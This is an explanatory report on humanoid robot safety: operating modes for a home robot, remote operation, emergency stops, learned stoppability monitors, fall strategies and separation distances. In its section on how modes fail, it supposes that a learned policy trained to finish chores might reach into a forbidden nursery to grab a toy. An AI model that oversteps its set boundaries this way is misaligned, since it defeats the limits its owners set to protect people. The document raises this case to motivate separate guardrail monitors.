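- An exit condition that ends the mode, even in the middle of a task.
- A fallback for when the robot cannot leave the mode in the normal way.

Makers tend to publish the first two and neglect the last three. A rule such as "adults only" has no effect without an entry test that checks for children. A robot that detects a forbidden situation may have no safe way to respond if it lacks a fallback.

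The IEEE study group behind Prather and Keller offers two scales for comparing modes, but only as examples for a future standards committee.

| Level | Interaction complexity: whom the robot must deal with | Applied learning: how far trained models determine behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody; full separation, as in a fenced cell | No learning; programmed controls and logic |
| 1 | Other robots | Trained models do specific jobs, but explicit code generates the behaviour |
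| 2 | Trained people | A policy trained beforehand plans the actions; conventional controllers carry them out |
| 3 | Untrained people | The planning policy keeps learning during operation |
| 4 | Vulnerable people, such as children, older people and patients | End-to-end learning, or one continuously learning policy governs everything |

The learning scale combines how much of the behaviour comes from training with whether training continues after sale. For example, 1X builds the "world model" of its home humanoid, NEO, on a video-generating model with 14 billion parameters, which it trained further on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data. If the company freezes such a model before release, the model goes beyond level 2 in how much it learned but lacks the continued learning of level 3. This difference matters to assessors because a frozen policy stays the same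 after they test it, so two separate ratings would serve them better.

### Six modes for a home humanoid

The table defines operating modes for an imaginary 30 kg two-legged robot. All the numbers are examples to show what form the limits take, and none are based on injury data.

| Mode | Tasks and place | People allowed | Limits | Supervision | Entry test | Exit condition | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
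| Docked | Charging and conversation, seated on the dock | Anyone | Arm and leg motors off | None | Dock senses the robot's full weight | Owner's command or scheduled chore | Stay seated |
| Working alone | Laundry and tidying in one closed room | Nobody | Walking 0.8 m/s; hands 1.0 m/s; load 5 kg | Owner reachable by phone | Door shut; two kinds of sensor find the room empty | Door opens, a sensor detects a person, or the chore ends | Put load down, sit |
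| Sharing a room | Carrying light items and walking between rooms, on dry, lit floors | Adult residents who have had a briefing | Walking 0.3 m/s; hands 0.25 m/s; load 2 kg | One such adult at home | No child or stranger in view; floor dry | New task needs another mode, or a child or stranger appears | Put load down, sit |
| Handing over | Passing one blunt object of up to 1 kg | One briefed adult, facing the robot | Feet still; hand 0.15 m/s; grip opens at a 10 N pull | The receiving adult | Adult asks and holds out a hand | Adult takes the object, or 10 seconds pass | Hold still, then withdraw the hand |
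| Remote operation | Chores and rooms the owner has approved | Briefed adults who know about the session | As for sharing a room | One trained operator per robot | Owner consents; link delay under 0.2 s | Session ends, delay passes 0.3 s, or a child or stranger appears | Ignore the operator, sit |
| Fault | None | Anyone | No movement once the robot is down | An adult must come | Any failed check or lost sensor | Adult inspects the robot and returns it to the dock | Cut power once the robot is down |

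On the interaction scale, working alone is level 0. Sharing a room, handing over and remote operation are level 2, because the adults present are familiar with the robot. Docked and fault are both level 4, because a toddler may be next to the robot. The level reflects who is present but not how much harm the robot could do to them, so a seated robot with its motors off scores higher than one that swings a laundry basket in an empty room.

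A Level 4 robot cannot choose who is beside it when a part breaks, so the way it gets down in fault mode has to be safe for the most vulnerable person in the home. The study group grades emergency-stop behaviour separately. At the lowest grade the robot simply cuts power, and at the highest it moves so that even a sudden collapse would miss people.

The working-alone mode could allow level 2 learning, in which a trained policy plans the chore, because a mistake there is more likely to break a plate than injure someone. The modes for sharing a room, handing over and remote operation would stay at level 1, where trained models recognise people and objects but explicit code or a human operator decides what the robot does. The docked and fault modes need no learned movement.

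The robot may change modes only as follows:

- Docked → sharing a room, remote operation or fault
- Sharing a room → docked, working alone, handing over or fault
- Working alone → sharing a room or fault
- Handing over → sharing a room or fault
- Remote operation → sharing a room or fault
- Fault → docked

Six modes allow 30 changes from one to another, and this list permits 14 of them. The robot passes through "sharing a room" on most journeys because it must assume people are present until it has checked. It may tighten its limits automatically, but it must pass an entry test before it loosens them. If a child or stranger appears while it is sharing a room, it sits down and enters fault mode.

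One of the 16 forbidden mode changes is from working alone directly to handing over. If someone opens the laundry-room door and holds out a hand for a towel, the robot must first switch to sharing a room, slow down and check whether the person is an adult resident. Until then it has been moving its hands at up to 1.0 m/s, more than six times the handover limit. A tester can try to provoke each of the 16 forbidden changes, in this case by opening the door at the worst moment.

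### How modes fail

*The robot misjudges who is present.* Suppose the entry test for working alone misses a person only once in a thousand times. If a robot enters this mode ten times a day, and somebody is in the room on one of those occasions, it would start work in an occupied room about once in three years. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports preorders for 10,000 robots in the first five days, and a fleet of that size would make the mistake ten times a day.

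These errors show up in the robot's records as a person who seems to appear in the room although the door has not opened. A second sensor of a different kind can reduce them. When the robot is unsure, it should also assume the more dangerous case. If it cannot tell whether someone is a short adult or a child, it should assume a child. If it mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, it loses a few minutes.

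*People do not know which mode is active.* This is known in aviation as mode confusion. Investigators of a 1992 airliner crash near Strasbourg thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. In a home, a person shows mode confusion by acting as if the robot were in another mode, for example by reaching for an object that the robot is not about to release.

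Makers can measure how well people understand the robot's modes by asking residents and first-time visitors what it will do next. Having few modes and giving each its own light and sound should help. The illuminated rings at NEO's ears show battery, attention and other states, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. AINews reports that they also change colour when a remote operator connects. A visitor who has never read the manual could easily mistake that change for a battery warning.

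*A learned policy ignores the boundary.* Amazon says owners of its wheeled home robot Astro can mark rooms as out of bounds in an app, and 1X promises similar zones for NEO. A humanoid's long arms make such zones harder to enforce. If the software checks only where the feet are, the robot can stand in a permitted hallway and reach into a forbidden nursery. A policy trained to finish chores may do this because reaching through the door lets it pick up a toy.

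Retraining the policy makes this rarer but does not rule it out. A separate monitor gives firmer protection by checking every part of the body against the mode's limits and overriding the policy when a limit would be broken. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for such separate guardrails. It also distinguishes *action safety*, which concerns physical limits, from *decision safety*, which concerns whether an action makes sense in its context. A robot could put a bottle of pills within a toddler's reach without breaking any speed, force or location limit, so the mode must also restrict tasks and objects.

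*Conditions can leave the domain in the middle of a task.* A glass breaks on the floor, the lights go out or a child wakes from a nap while the robot is carrying a full basket. The records would show a long delay between the exit condition and the robot stopping. Designers can reduce this delay by splitting chores into short steps that each end with the load in a stable place. The entry test can also check whether the robot could safely abandon the chore, as well as whether it could complete it. If the robot could not safely abandon the chore, as may be the case on a staircase, it should not start.

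### Remote operation

Remote operation needs its own mode because its weaknesses differ from those of autonomous operation. A human operator may understand a messy kitchen better than a learned planner, but sees it through cameras, acts after a delay and can lose the connection. If the link delay is 0.3 seconds and the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, a robot walking at 0.3 m/s covers 0.3 m before it begins to stop. At 1.4 m/s, the walking speed that 1X lists for NEO, it covers 1.4 m. The robot therefore has to detect people and enforce its limits by itself, even under remote control.

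Operators can also make mistakes at slow speed. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes experiments in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid in front of two neighbouring electrical safety switches. The researchers added a runtime filter that uses the robot's own colour and depth camera and accounts for which switch is the target. Distance protects the operator from the electricity, but the paper stresses that the hazards remain.

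*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), whose authors include an employee of the remote-driving company Vay, proposes a separate operating domain for remote control. It bases the domain on the vehicle's ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable end state when something goes wrong. A useful equivalent for humanoids would be to allow remote control only where the robot could get down safely on its own if the link failed.

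1X has disclosed a fair amount about NEO's remote operators but less about the robot's limits. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), published when preorders opened, explains that an owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through chores it does not know. AINews reports that the owner must consent each time an expert connects and can end the session at any point. The Jerusalem Post describes no-go zones and a way to blur people so that the operator cannot see them, both of which also address privacy.

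The company describes NEO as autonomous by default, but most reporting suggests that operators do much of the harder work. Chief executive Bernt Børnich conceded that remote workers would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025) cautioned that the robot "still needs help". This October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Computerra, still described NEO as working under an operator in a headset. Notebookcheck reports that 1X has not said which functions will work without human help at launch.

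An assessor would need that list because each function requires evidence from the mode in which the robot will perform it. If remote workers had used NEO to fold a thousand loads of laundry, the assessor would know that its hands are good enough for the job but would still need evidence that its own software can fold laundry safely with a resident in the room.

Promotional videos are weaker evidence still. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) repeats a Wired report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a NEO demonstration. In *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the small website Token Runner checked ten makers' videos. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One was partly labelled, five came with no statement either way, and the site could not check the last, from 1X.

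1X also lets owners steer NEO themselves from anywhere, using a phone app and a headset. This should be a separate mode from an expert session, since the owner may have no training and may be using hotel wifi. NEO's published specifications give only one walking speed and one hand speed (8.0 m/s), with no lower figures for either kind of remote control. Consent is also incomplete, because the owner agrees to an expert session on behalf of guests, children and cleaners who may not know that a stranger is controlling the robot. An opinion article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should make remote work NEO's main purpose, but be upfront about when a person is in control.

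### Narrow modes and general-purpose robots

People buy a general-purpose robot so that they do not have to list its uses in advance. 1X (2026) advertises a world model that lets NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", even with objects and places it has never encountered. The imaginary robot in the table would disappoint anyone who paid $20,000 for that, because in a home with a toddler it would spend much of the day sitting on the floor until an adult reset it. Frustrated owners might then try to bypass the checks, for example by registering a child as an adult. If people routinely bypass a strict mode, it may protect them less than a looser mode they accept.

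A mode can be defined partly by the hazards it excludes, leaving the choice of chores open. For example, it could permit any task in an empty room as long as the load is light and the robot touches nothing hot, sharp or toxic. 1X already sets some limits of this sort for its robot NEO, which cannot pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* adds that NEO is not meant for outdoor use. The outdoor limit is easy to enforce, but the limit on sharp objects is much harder because a robot that empties a dishwasher has to recognise every knife.

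The rest of the answer is to start with a small domain and widen it as evidence comes in. 1X took a step in this direction in April, when it gave its own employees priority for new robots so that it could test them in homes before customers received theirs. Employees are a convenient first group but an unusual one, because they know the robot's weaknesses, which puts them near level 2 on the interaction scale. But 1X promised customers that the robot would open the door to guests from the first day, and guests are at level 3.

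Widening the permitted operating conditions works best when the maker changes one condition at a time and decides beforehand what result would halt the process. For example, it might admit visitors while keeping the same rooms, chores and speeds. If 500 robots each met two visitors a day under close supervision, the fleet would have 30,000 encounters in a month. If none led to harmful contact, the maker could be 95% confident that the rate of harmful contact was below one in 10,000 encounters. The same fleet would need about 82 years to show in this way that the rate was below one in ten million. Staged widening can expose common problems, but a maker still needs hard limits on speed, force and falls to guard against rare and severe ones.

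## Designing a safe stop for a robot that can fall

Every limit on speed or force depends on the robot being able to stop when it reaches the limit. Most machines are easy to stop because an engineer can design them so that any fault cuts the power. A walking robot that loses power falls over, so its maker has to design the stop as carefully as any other movement and then convince an assessor that it will work.

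### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a manual page for an industrial arm, describes them roughly as follows:

- *Category 0:* the machine cuts power to its motors immediately.
- *Category 1:* the machine brakes under control and cuts the power once it has stopped.
- *Category 2:* the machine brakes under control and keeps the power on afterwards.

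*Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, allows engineers to use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but category 2 only to change operating mode. Practice with collaborative arms is a little looser, since an arm may hold still under power beside a person. A separate safety function checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves, so removing power is still the last resort.

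Wheeled warehouse robots show why engineers trust cutting power as a last resort. On the robot described in MiR's *Safety functions overview*, the emergency stop button triggers a category 0 stop and engages spring-applied brakes. Springs close these brakes, and only electricity holds them open, so the robot stops and stays stopped whether someone presses the button, the power cable is cut or the battery dies. Engineers call such a machine *fail-passive* because it reaches its safe state by losing power and needs no further control to stay there.

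### Why walking reverses the rule

The safe state of a walking biped is a balanced standstill. To hold it, the robot needs power in its leg motors, sensors that measure its posture, and a controller that keeps correcting its balance. A conventional stop can work without any of these. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the *fail-passive gap*.

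A humanoid with every joint locked may still fall, depending on its pose when the joints lock. In the stability chapter of the IEEE study group's report, Beiter, DeHart and colleagues advise assessors to assume that a locked pose is unstable. They also point to the usual requirement that a stop must not introduce new hazards. A humanoid may have to take a step or throw out an arm to stay upright, and either movement could hit the person it is stopping for.

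Agility's early Digit fell when it lost contact with its external safety controller. In a March 2025 Business Wire release, the company announced a category 1 stop for Digit and an onboard safety computer for functions at performance level d (PL d). That level does not automatically apply to the whole stop, because the computer only sends the command and the legs have to carry it out. The same year, Wise told a conference that humanoids still lacked even the basic red button that stops a robot, according to Tech Briefs.

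Four-legged robots are easier to stop safely because they can sit down before losing power. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, part of the programming guide for its robot Spot, offers one command that cuts motor power at once and another that makes the robot stop, sit down and then cut power. The company recommends sitting first where possible, because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. Once Spot is on the floor it is fail-passive again, so its safety depends on active control only while it stops and sits. The robot also needs room to stop, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of another four-legged robot to allow about one metre for a safety stop on flat ground and more on slopes.

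### A humanoid inside a conventional safety system

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens published the most detailed attempt so far to apply ordinary machine safety to a walking humanoid. They built as much of the stopping system as they could from certified industrial parts, to find out exactly where certification fails.

Their robot was a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. It picked up a one-inch cube at one station, walked to another and put the cube down. A conveyor closed off most of the cell. Across the open side the team installed a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through. The safety function has three parts:

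- *Detection:* the light curtain or an emergency stop button registers the danger.
- *Evaluation:* a safety-rated industrial controller decides that the robot must stop, and blocks any restart until an operator resets it.
- *Reaction:* a wireless message reaches the robot, whose own software brings it to a balanced standstill.

The message uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds sequence numbers and error checks so that safety signals can travel over an ordinary network. It has a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if valid messages cease. The robot's laser scanner can also trigger a stop for obstacles, but the team left this out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level.

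Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on a conventional machine as an example of a complete calculation. Detection contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, evaluation 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ and reaction 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, or about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of nonstop operation, which is better than PL e requires. The reaction figure is low because that part uses two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power, and the controller checks both.

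The humanoid cell uses a wireless link, an ordinary onboard computer and Unitree's proprietary balance controller instead of contactors, and nobody has a failure rate for that combination. Without one, the overall failure rate of the safety chain can't be calculated, so the chain has no performance level, however good the light curtain is. The team moved this gap as close to the legs as possible by running standard industrial control software on the robot itself. This gives the stop command a well-defined entry point, but the computer is not safety-rated, so its software cannot be either.

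Ding and colleagues do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete robot. The reference figures apply to the reference design's components, so the detection and evaluation parts of the humanoid cell still need their own calculation. Established methods make that calculation routine, but there is no accepted method for the reaction part.

### How long the stop takes

The team also divided the response time into steps and recorded where each figure came from.

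| Step | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms | Measurement |
| Watchdog expires if messages cease | up to 192 ms | Configuration |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
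| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the slowest steps if the wireless message arrives normally. If the message is lost and the robot has to wait for the watchdog, the sum is 1.27 seconds. The longer time is safer for deciding how far people must stay from the robot, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers assume when they position a light curtain, covers another 25 cm in the extra time.

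The mechanical stop accounts for most of the total either way, so faster electronics would help little. The cell needed only one wireless access point. A larger site could make the wireless part slower, because a robot crossing a warehouse has to switch between several access points and its watchdog must allow for the interruptions.

The team then cut communication in four ways while the robot was moving: they switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired link and halted the safety controller. They ran each test three times. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is an improvement on a robot that falls when it loses contact, and the times are close to the budget's prediction for the watchdog plus the mechanical stop.

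Twelve successes are still weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fell in 22% of such stops would have about a 5% chance of passing all twelve trials, so the results rule out only failure rates above about 22% at 95% confidence. The trials also covered only one kind of fault, which was outside the robot. The balance controller was working each time, so the trials did not test what happens when that controller crashes, a posture sensor fails or a motor reaches the limit of its strength. The researchers planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, including a person breaking the light curtain while the robot walks, but have not yet reported those results.

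The robot's stop category is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the stop to category 1 but say they have not verified this. A category 1 stop ends with the power off, whereas their robot uses power to stay upright. The stop looks more like category 2, which conventional practice does not accept as an emergency stop.

### Stopping in mid-step

The mechanical stop takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, depending partly on where the robot is in its stride when the signal arrives. A robot with both feet on the ground has a broad base and can slow down quickly. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stop, because its body is already moving past the foot it stands on.

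A standard simplified model treats the robot as a single weight on a massless leg. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot on a spot called the *capture point*, which lies ahead of its centre of mass by

distance = v × √(h / g)

where v is the forward speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, the distance is about 13 cm at 0.5 m/s and 27 cm at 1 m/s. If the toes of the supporting foot reach only 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot cannot stop at either speed without another step.

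A biped that brakes too hard falls, possibly onto the person it was stopping for. As the robot slows down, the pressure under its feet shifts towards the toes, and once it reaches the edge of the feet, any further braking tips the robot forward. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the task as minimising stopping time and distance while staying within the range from which the robot can still recover its balance.

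An assessor has to use the stopping time for the worst moment in the stride, and random trials can miss that moment. If it takes up a tenth of each stride, twelve randomly timed stops have a 28% chance of missing it. A better test would deliberately trigger the stop at many points in the stride, at several speeds and with different loads.

False alarms are also more dangerous for a robot that can fall. An unnecessary conveyor stop wastes a minute of the operator's time, but each unnecessary stop by a biped carries a small risk of a fall. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting how often the system triggers a stop, keeping the walking speed low enough for the robot to recover, and adding physical protection against falls in case the balance controller fails. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that robots should slow down,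 reroute or pause before they resort to an emergency stop. FORT sells safety systems and so has an interest in this argument, but it is sound for bipeds as long as the milder responses are reliable enough that people do not need the full stop more often.

### Predicting whether a stop would succeed

A robot could try to recognise bad moments for stopping in advance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. Their monitor estimates whether a fallback controller, a separate controller that takes over in an emergency, could stop the robot safely from its current state.

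They define success as a *reach-avoid* problem: the robot must reach a target condition and avoid every forbidden one on the way. The target is a minimum-risk condition, here an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. The forbidden conditions are falls, collisions and joints beyond their limits. For a state x, the *stoppability* is

V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, starting from x, reaches the target within a time limit without ever entering a forbidden condition.

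A state x counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a threshold α. Whether a state is stoppable depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot, so a better controller can make more states stoppable, and any change to the controller makes the old measurements obsolete.

The researchers used a simulator to estimate V because they could not make a real robot fall thousands of times. They recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. They then loaded the recorded states into the simulator, triggered the fallback controller from each one and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the outcome. They used 40 runs of the real robot and 400 simulated runs. To save effort, they sampled more densely where the monitor made mistakes. With about 7,300 samples, this method detected 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3%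 for a similar number of evenly spaced samples.

More cautious settings make the monitor miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. In a simulated test, the most cautious setting recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62.1% of safe ones, so it would have raised a false alarm in more than a third of safe states. A middle setting recognised about 94% of each. The most permissive setting recognised 98.9% of safe states but missed almost one in five unsafe states.

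On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable because a missed danger is much worse. That reasoning suits a machine that can stop harmlessly better than a biped, which risks falling at every unnecessary stop. The labels for this test came from simulated stops that started from recorded states, so the 94.1% measures agreement with the simulator rather than the share of real falls that the monitor predicted.

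How well the monitor recognizes unsafe states also depends on the type of failure. In most of the unsafe states in this task, the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something during the stop, because the fallback controller did not take the surroundings into account. The monitor may therefore have learned mainly where the robot's arms would hit the furniture. It did worse on a failure that involves balance. When the researchers raised the floor friction in simulation, recognition of unsafe states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. They explain that feet normally slip a little during hard braking, which absorbs some of the motion, but on a grippier floor the feet hold and the robot tips over their edges. A rubber mat could therefore more than double the share of unsafe states that the monitor misses.

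If the monitor is used to trigger stops, the alarm has to come while the robot can still stop safely, because after that the fallback controller will probably fail. This requires predicting where the robot is heading as well as assessing its present state. Sun and colleagues leave connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic to future work, but the monitor could already be useful at the design stage. In the simulated task, more than a quarter of evenly sampled states were unsafe to stop from, which is a strong reason to fix the fallback controller or move the furniture before relying on any alarm.

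### Why 99% detection is not SIL 2

Detecting more than 99% of unsafe states does not by itself show that a monitor satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, although Sun and colleagues claim it does. Their percentage is the share of sampled states that the monitor classified correctly, while SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour for a function in continuous use. To convert one to the other, an assessor needs to know how often unsafe states occur.

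Suppose the robot enters an unsafe state ten times an hour. At the monitor's most cautious setting it misses 0.62% of them:

10 × 0.0062 = 0.062 missed unsafe states per hour

That is about one miss every 16 hours. The SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, so the monitor's rate would be 62,000 times too high. Not every miss would hurt someone, because the robot might leave the unsafe state before anything required it to stop. But even if only one miss in a thousand coincided with a need to stop, the rate would still be 62 times too high. The monitor would meet the limit on its own only if the robot entered an unsafe state less than once every 6,200 hours, or about eight and a half months of nonstop operation.

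The 99% figure resembles a requirement in a different part of IEC 61508. For safety functions that a machine needs no more than once a year, the standard limits the probability of failure each time the function is needed, and for SIL 2 that probability must be below one in a hundred. This limit might apply to an emergency valve in a chemical plant, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that checks a walking robot continuously.

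A SIL also involves more than a failure rate. Beiter, DeHart and colleagues note that the SIL 2 route for industrial robots' main safety functions requires hardware that still works after one fault. They doubt that SIL and PL alone are suitable measures for balance, since a robot can fall with every component working, and argue that success rates describe that risk better.

A later study by Ding and colleagues, who include three of the Siemens researchers from the monitor paper, is more cautious. It concludes that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the failure-rate argument that certification needs.

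### Choosing how the robot should end up

The IEEE study group's example scale for fault behaviour offers a way to compare designs. In the classification chapter of the group's report, Beiter, DeHart and colleagues describe five levels:

- *Level 0:* the robot cuts power to everything immediately.
- *Level 1:* brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- *Level 2:* the robot makes itself smaller by curling up and covering dangerous parts, regardless of what is around it.
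- *Level 3:* the robot observes its surroundings, then plans and carries out a quick move to a safe state. A sublevel, 3-1, adds enough reserve power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails.
- *Level 4:* the robot always moves in such a way that a sudden failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for instance by keeping a pose from which it would collapse away from people.

A robot is rated at the highest level it can achieve, which can be misleading. A humanoid that plans a careful descent when everything works is rated level 3, even if a dead battery would make it fall like a level 0 machine. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate rating for each important fault, such as loss of the battery, the main computer or the cameras. The table applies the scale to the main design choices. The levels are approximate because the group did not rate these designs itself.

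| End state | Approximate level | What must keep working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | No clear match; 3 if the robot takes account of people | Power, sensors and balance control until someone intervenes | A later fault still causes a fall |
| Kneeling or sitting, then power off | 2, or 3 if the robot first checks for people | Control during the descent | Can trap or trip someone; needs clear floor |
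| Curling up during a fall | 2 | Control during the fall | The robot may still land on someone |
| Falling away from people | 3, or 4 if every pose allows for it | Knowledge of where people are; at level 3, control as well | No safe direction in a crowd |
| Wheeled base that is stable without power | 1 | Brakes that engage without power | Can tip if badly loaded; cannot climb stairs |

*Standing still* is the quickest option and leaves the robot ready to resume work, so it suits brief interruptions but not long ones. A robot that stands for ten minutes until somebody resets it depends on its balance controller 300 times as long as one that takes two seconds to sit down. The difference in risk is smaller than that because sitting down is harder to control than standing, but once the robot is seated, no later fault can make it fall.

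*Kneeling or sitting* is therefore probably the best default for a legged robot on a level floor. Digit 5 appears to do this. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A maker still has to show that the robot can get down from every pose its tasks involve, including leaning over a shelf with a full tote, where it may need to put the load down first. Sitting also doesn't help anyone already under the robot, and a robot on a staircase may have nowhere to sit.

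*Curling up* has been studied more, but mostly as a way to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a network that predicts unavoidable falls with a controller that takes over and reduces damage to the robot's sensors, motors and frame, including in falls while running at 3 m/s. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared ways for a G1 to fall and found that collapsing with no motor torque caused the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several impacts above 400 newtons. This supports keeping the motors on during a fall, but it does not show that a controlled fall is gentler for a person underneath, because a robot could protect its head by landing on someone with its hip.

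Padding works even without power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested a robot with soft protective parts in several kinds of fall, including one after it lost power while dancing. The researchers also trained the robot to turn so that the protected areas landed first. Soft surfaces should also spread the force of an impact on a person, but they don't reduce the weight that then rests on that person. For hazardous areas, the report's stability chapter, by Beiter, DeHart and colleagues, suggests airbags or an overhead gantry that could catch the robot. A gantry largely removes the hazard but confines the robot to one place.

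*Falling away from people* deals with the danger most directly. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) cites earlier work in which a small NAO humanoid changed the path of its fall to avoid injuring people in front of it. This is much harder for a robot of Digit's weight, because it has only a moment to act and must detect where everyone is. In the same chapter, Beiter, DeHart and colleagues propose testing it by deliberately disturbing the robot and checking that it falls in the intended direction. The test should include people-sized dummies on more than one side, because a robot in a narrow aisle may have nowhere safe to fall.

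A *wheeled base* that is stable without power avoids most of the problem. It scores only level 1, but it can be safer than a level 3 biped because the scale measures the sophistication of the response, not the remaining risk. The base can cut its power and brake, so its maker can use the same kind of certified contactors as the Siemens reference design. The robot can still tip if it holds a heavy load too far out or brakes sharply with its arms raised, but engineers can calculate the safe limits in advance. For work on a flat warehouse floor, a buyer should ask whether legs add enough to justify giving up a stop that assessors already know how to certify.

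## Setting speeds, distances and contact forces around people

A stop protects someone only if the robot halts before reaching them, or if any contact before it halts is too weak to hurt. Engineers have an established method for each case. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot as people come closer, so that it cannot reach anyone while moving. *Power and force limiting* lets the robot touch people but keeps the force and pressure below set limits.

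Separation suits fast, heavy or strong robots with plenty of room, such as a humanoid that carries totes down a warehouse aisle. It depends on sensors that reliably detect people at a distance, and it rules out tasks that involve touching them. Force limiting suits handing someone a cup, or working in a narrow kitchen where a robot that kept its distance would hardly move. A robot can also combine the two, using separation while it walks and force limiting when it stands still and moves only its hands. Both methods were designed for machines that stay upright when they stop, so neither fits a humanoid without changes.

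### How far away people must stay

ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a safeguard, such as a light curtain, and the hazard behind it:

S = K × T + C

- *S* is the distance from the place where the safeguard detects a person to the nearest point the hazard can reach.
- *K* is the assumed speed of the person, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand.
- *T* is the total time from detection to standstill.
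- *C* allows for how far a person can reach through the safeguard before it reacts. For a light curtain it is 8 × (d − 14) mm, where *d* is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

The Siemens test cell in which Ding and colleagues stopped a walking humanoid had a worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 seconds. If its curtain detects objects 30 mm wide, about the thickness of a hand, the distance is

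S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 1,888 mm

or about 1.9 m. The cell is only 1.5 m deep, so a curtain across its open side would be too close wherever the robot stood. It would have to stand at least 0.4 m in front of the cell, and further out if the robot can come near the opening. A finer curtain that detects a 14 mm finger would save only 13 cm. Faster legs would help much more. If every mechanical stop took 0.3 seconds, the shortest time in the team's measurements, the distance would drop to about 0.8 m.

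If the wireless stop message is lost, the stopping time rises to 1.27 seconds. If the robot is walking towards the person, its speed has to be added to theirs.

| Situation | Stopping time | Closing speed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message arrives, robot not approaching | 1.1 s | 1.6 m/s | 1.9 m |
| Message lost, robot not approaching | 1.27 s | 1.6 m/s | 2.2 m |
| Message lost, robot approaching at 0.5 m/s | 1.27 s | 2.1 m/s | 2.8 m |
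| Message lost, robot approaching at 1 m/s | 1.27 s | 2.6 m/s | 3.4 m |

The last two rows slightly overstate the distance because they assume that the robot walks at full speed until it stops. Ding and colleagues' formula is even more cautious because it multiplies the robot's speed by the whole response time, which already includes braking, and then adds a braking distance. They limit the problem by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks between, and they describe *S* as a worst-case bound, not a certified distance.

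A robot that monitors separation with its own sensors can recalculate the protective distance as it moves. ISO allows this distance to be fixed or variable, so the robot may come closer to a person if it first slows down. But because there is no light curtain at a known position, the calculation must include the possible error in the person's measured position. If the robot's cameras can be wrong by 20 cm, the protective distance must be 20 cm longer.

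### Room to fall

The formula covers the danger only until the robot stops, but a humanoid can still fall over after that. To allow for this, the stability chapter of the IEEE report by Prather and Keller suggests a keep-clear zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. The zone's shape changes with the robot's direction of movement. If a person approaches the zone, the robot puts both feet on the floor and holds almost still, preferably in a pose from which it would fall away from them. The chapter offers this as an illustration, not as a proposed requirement.

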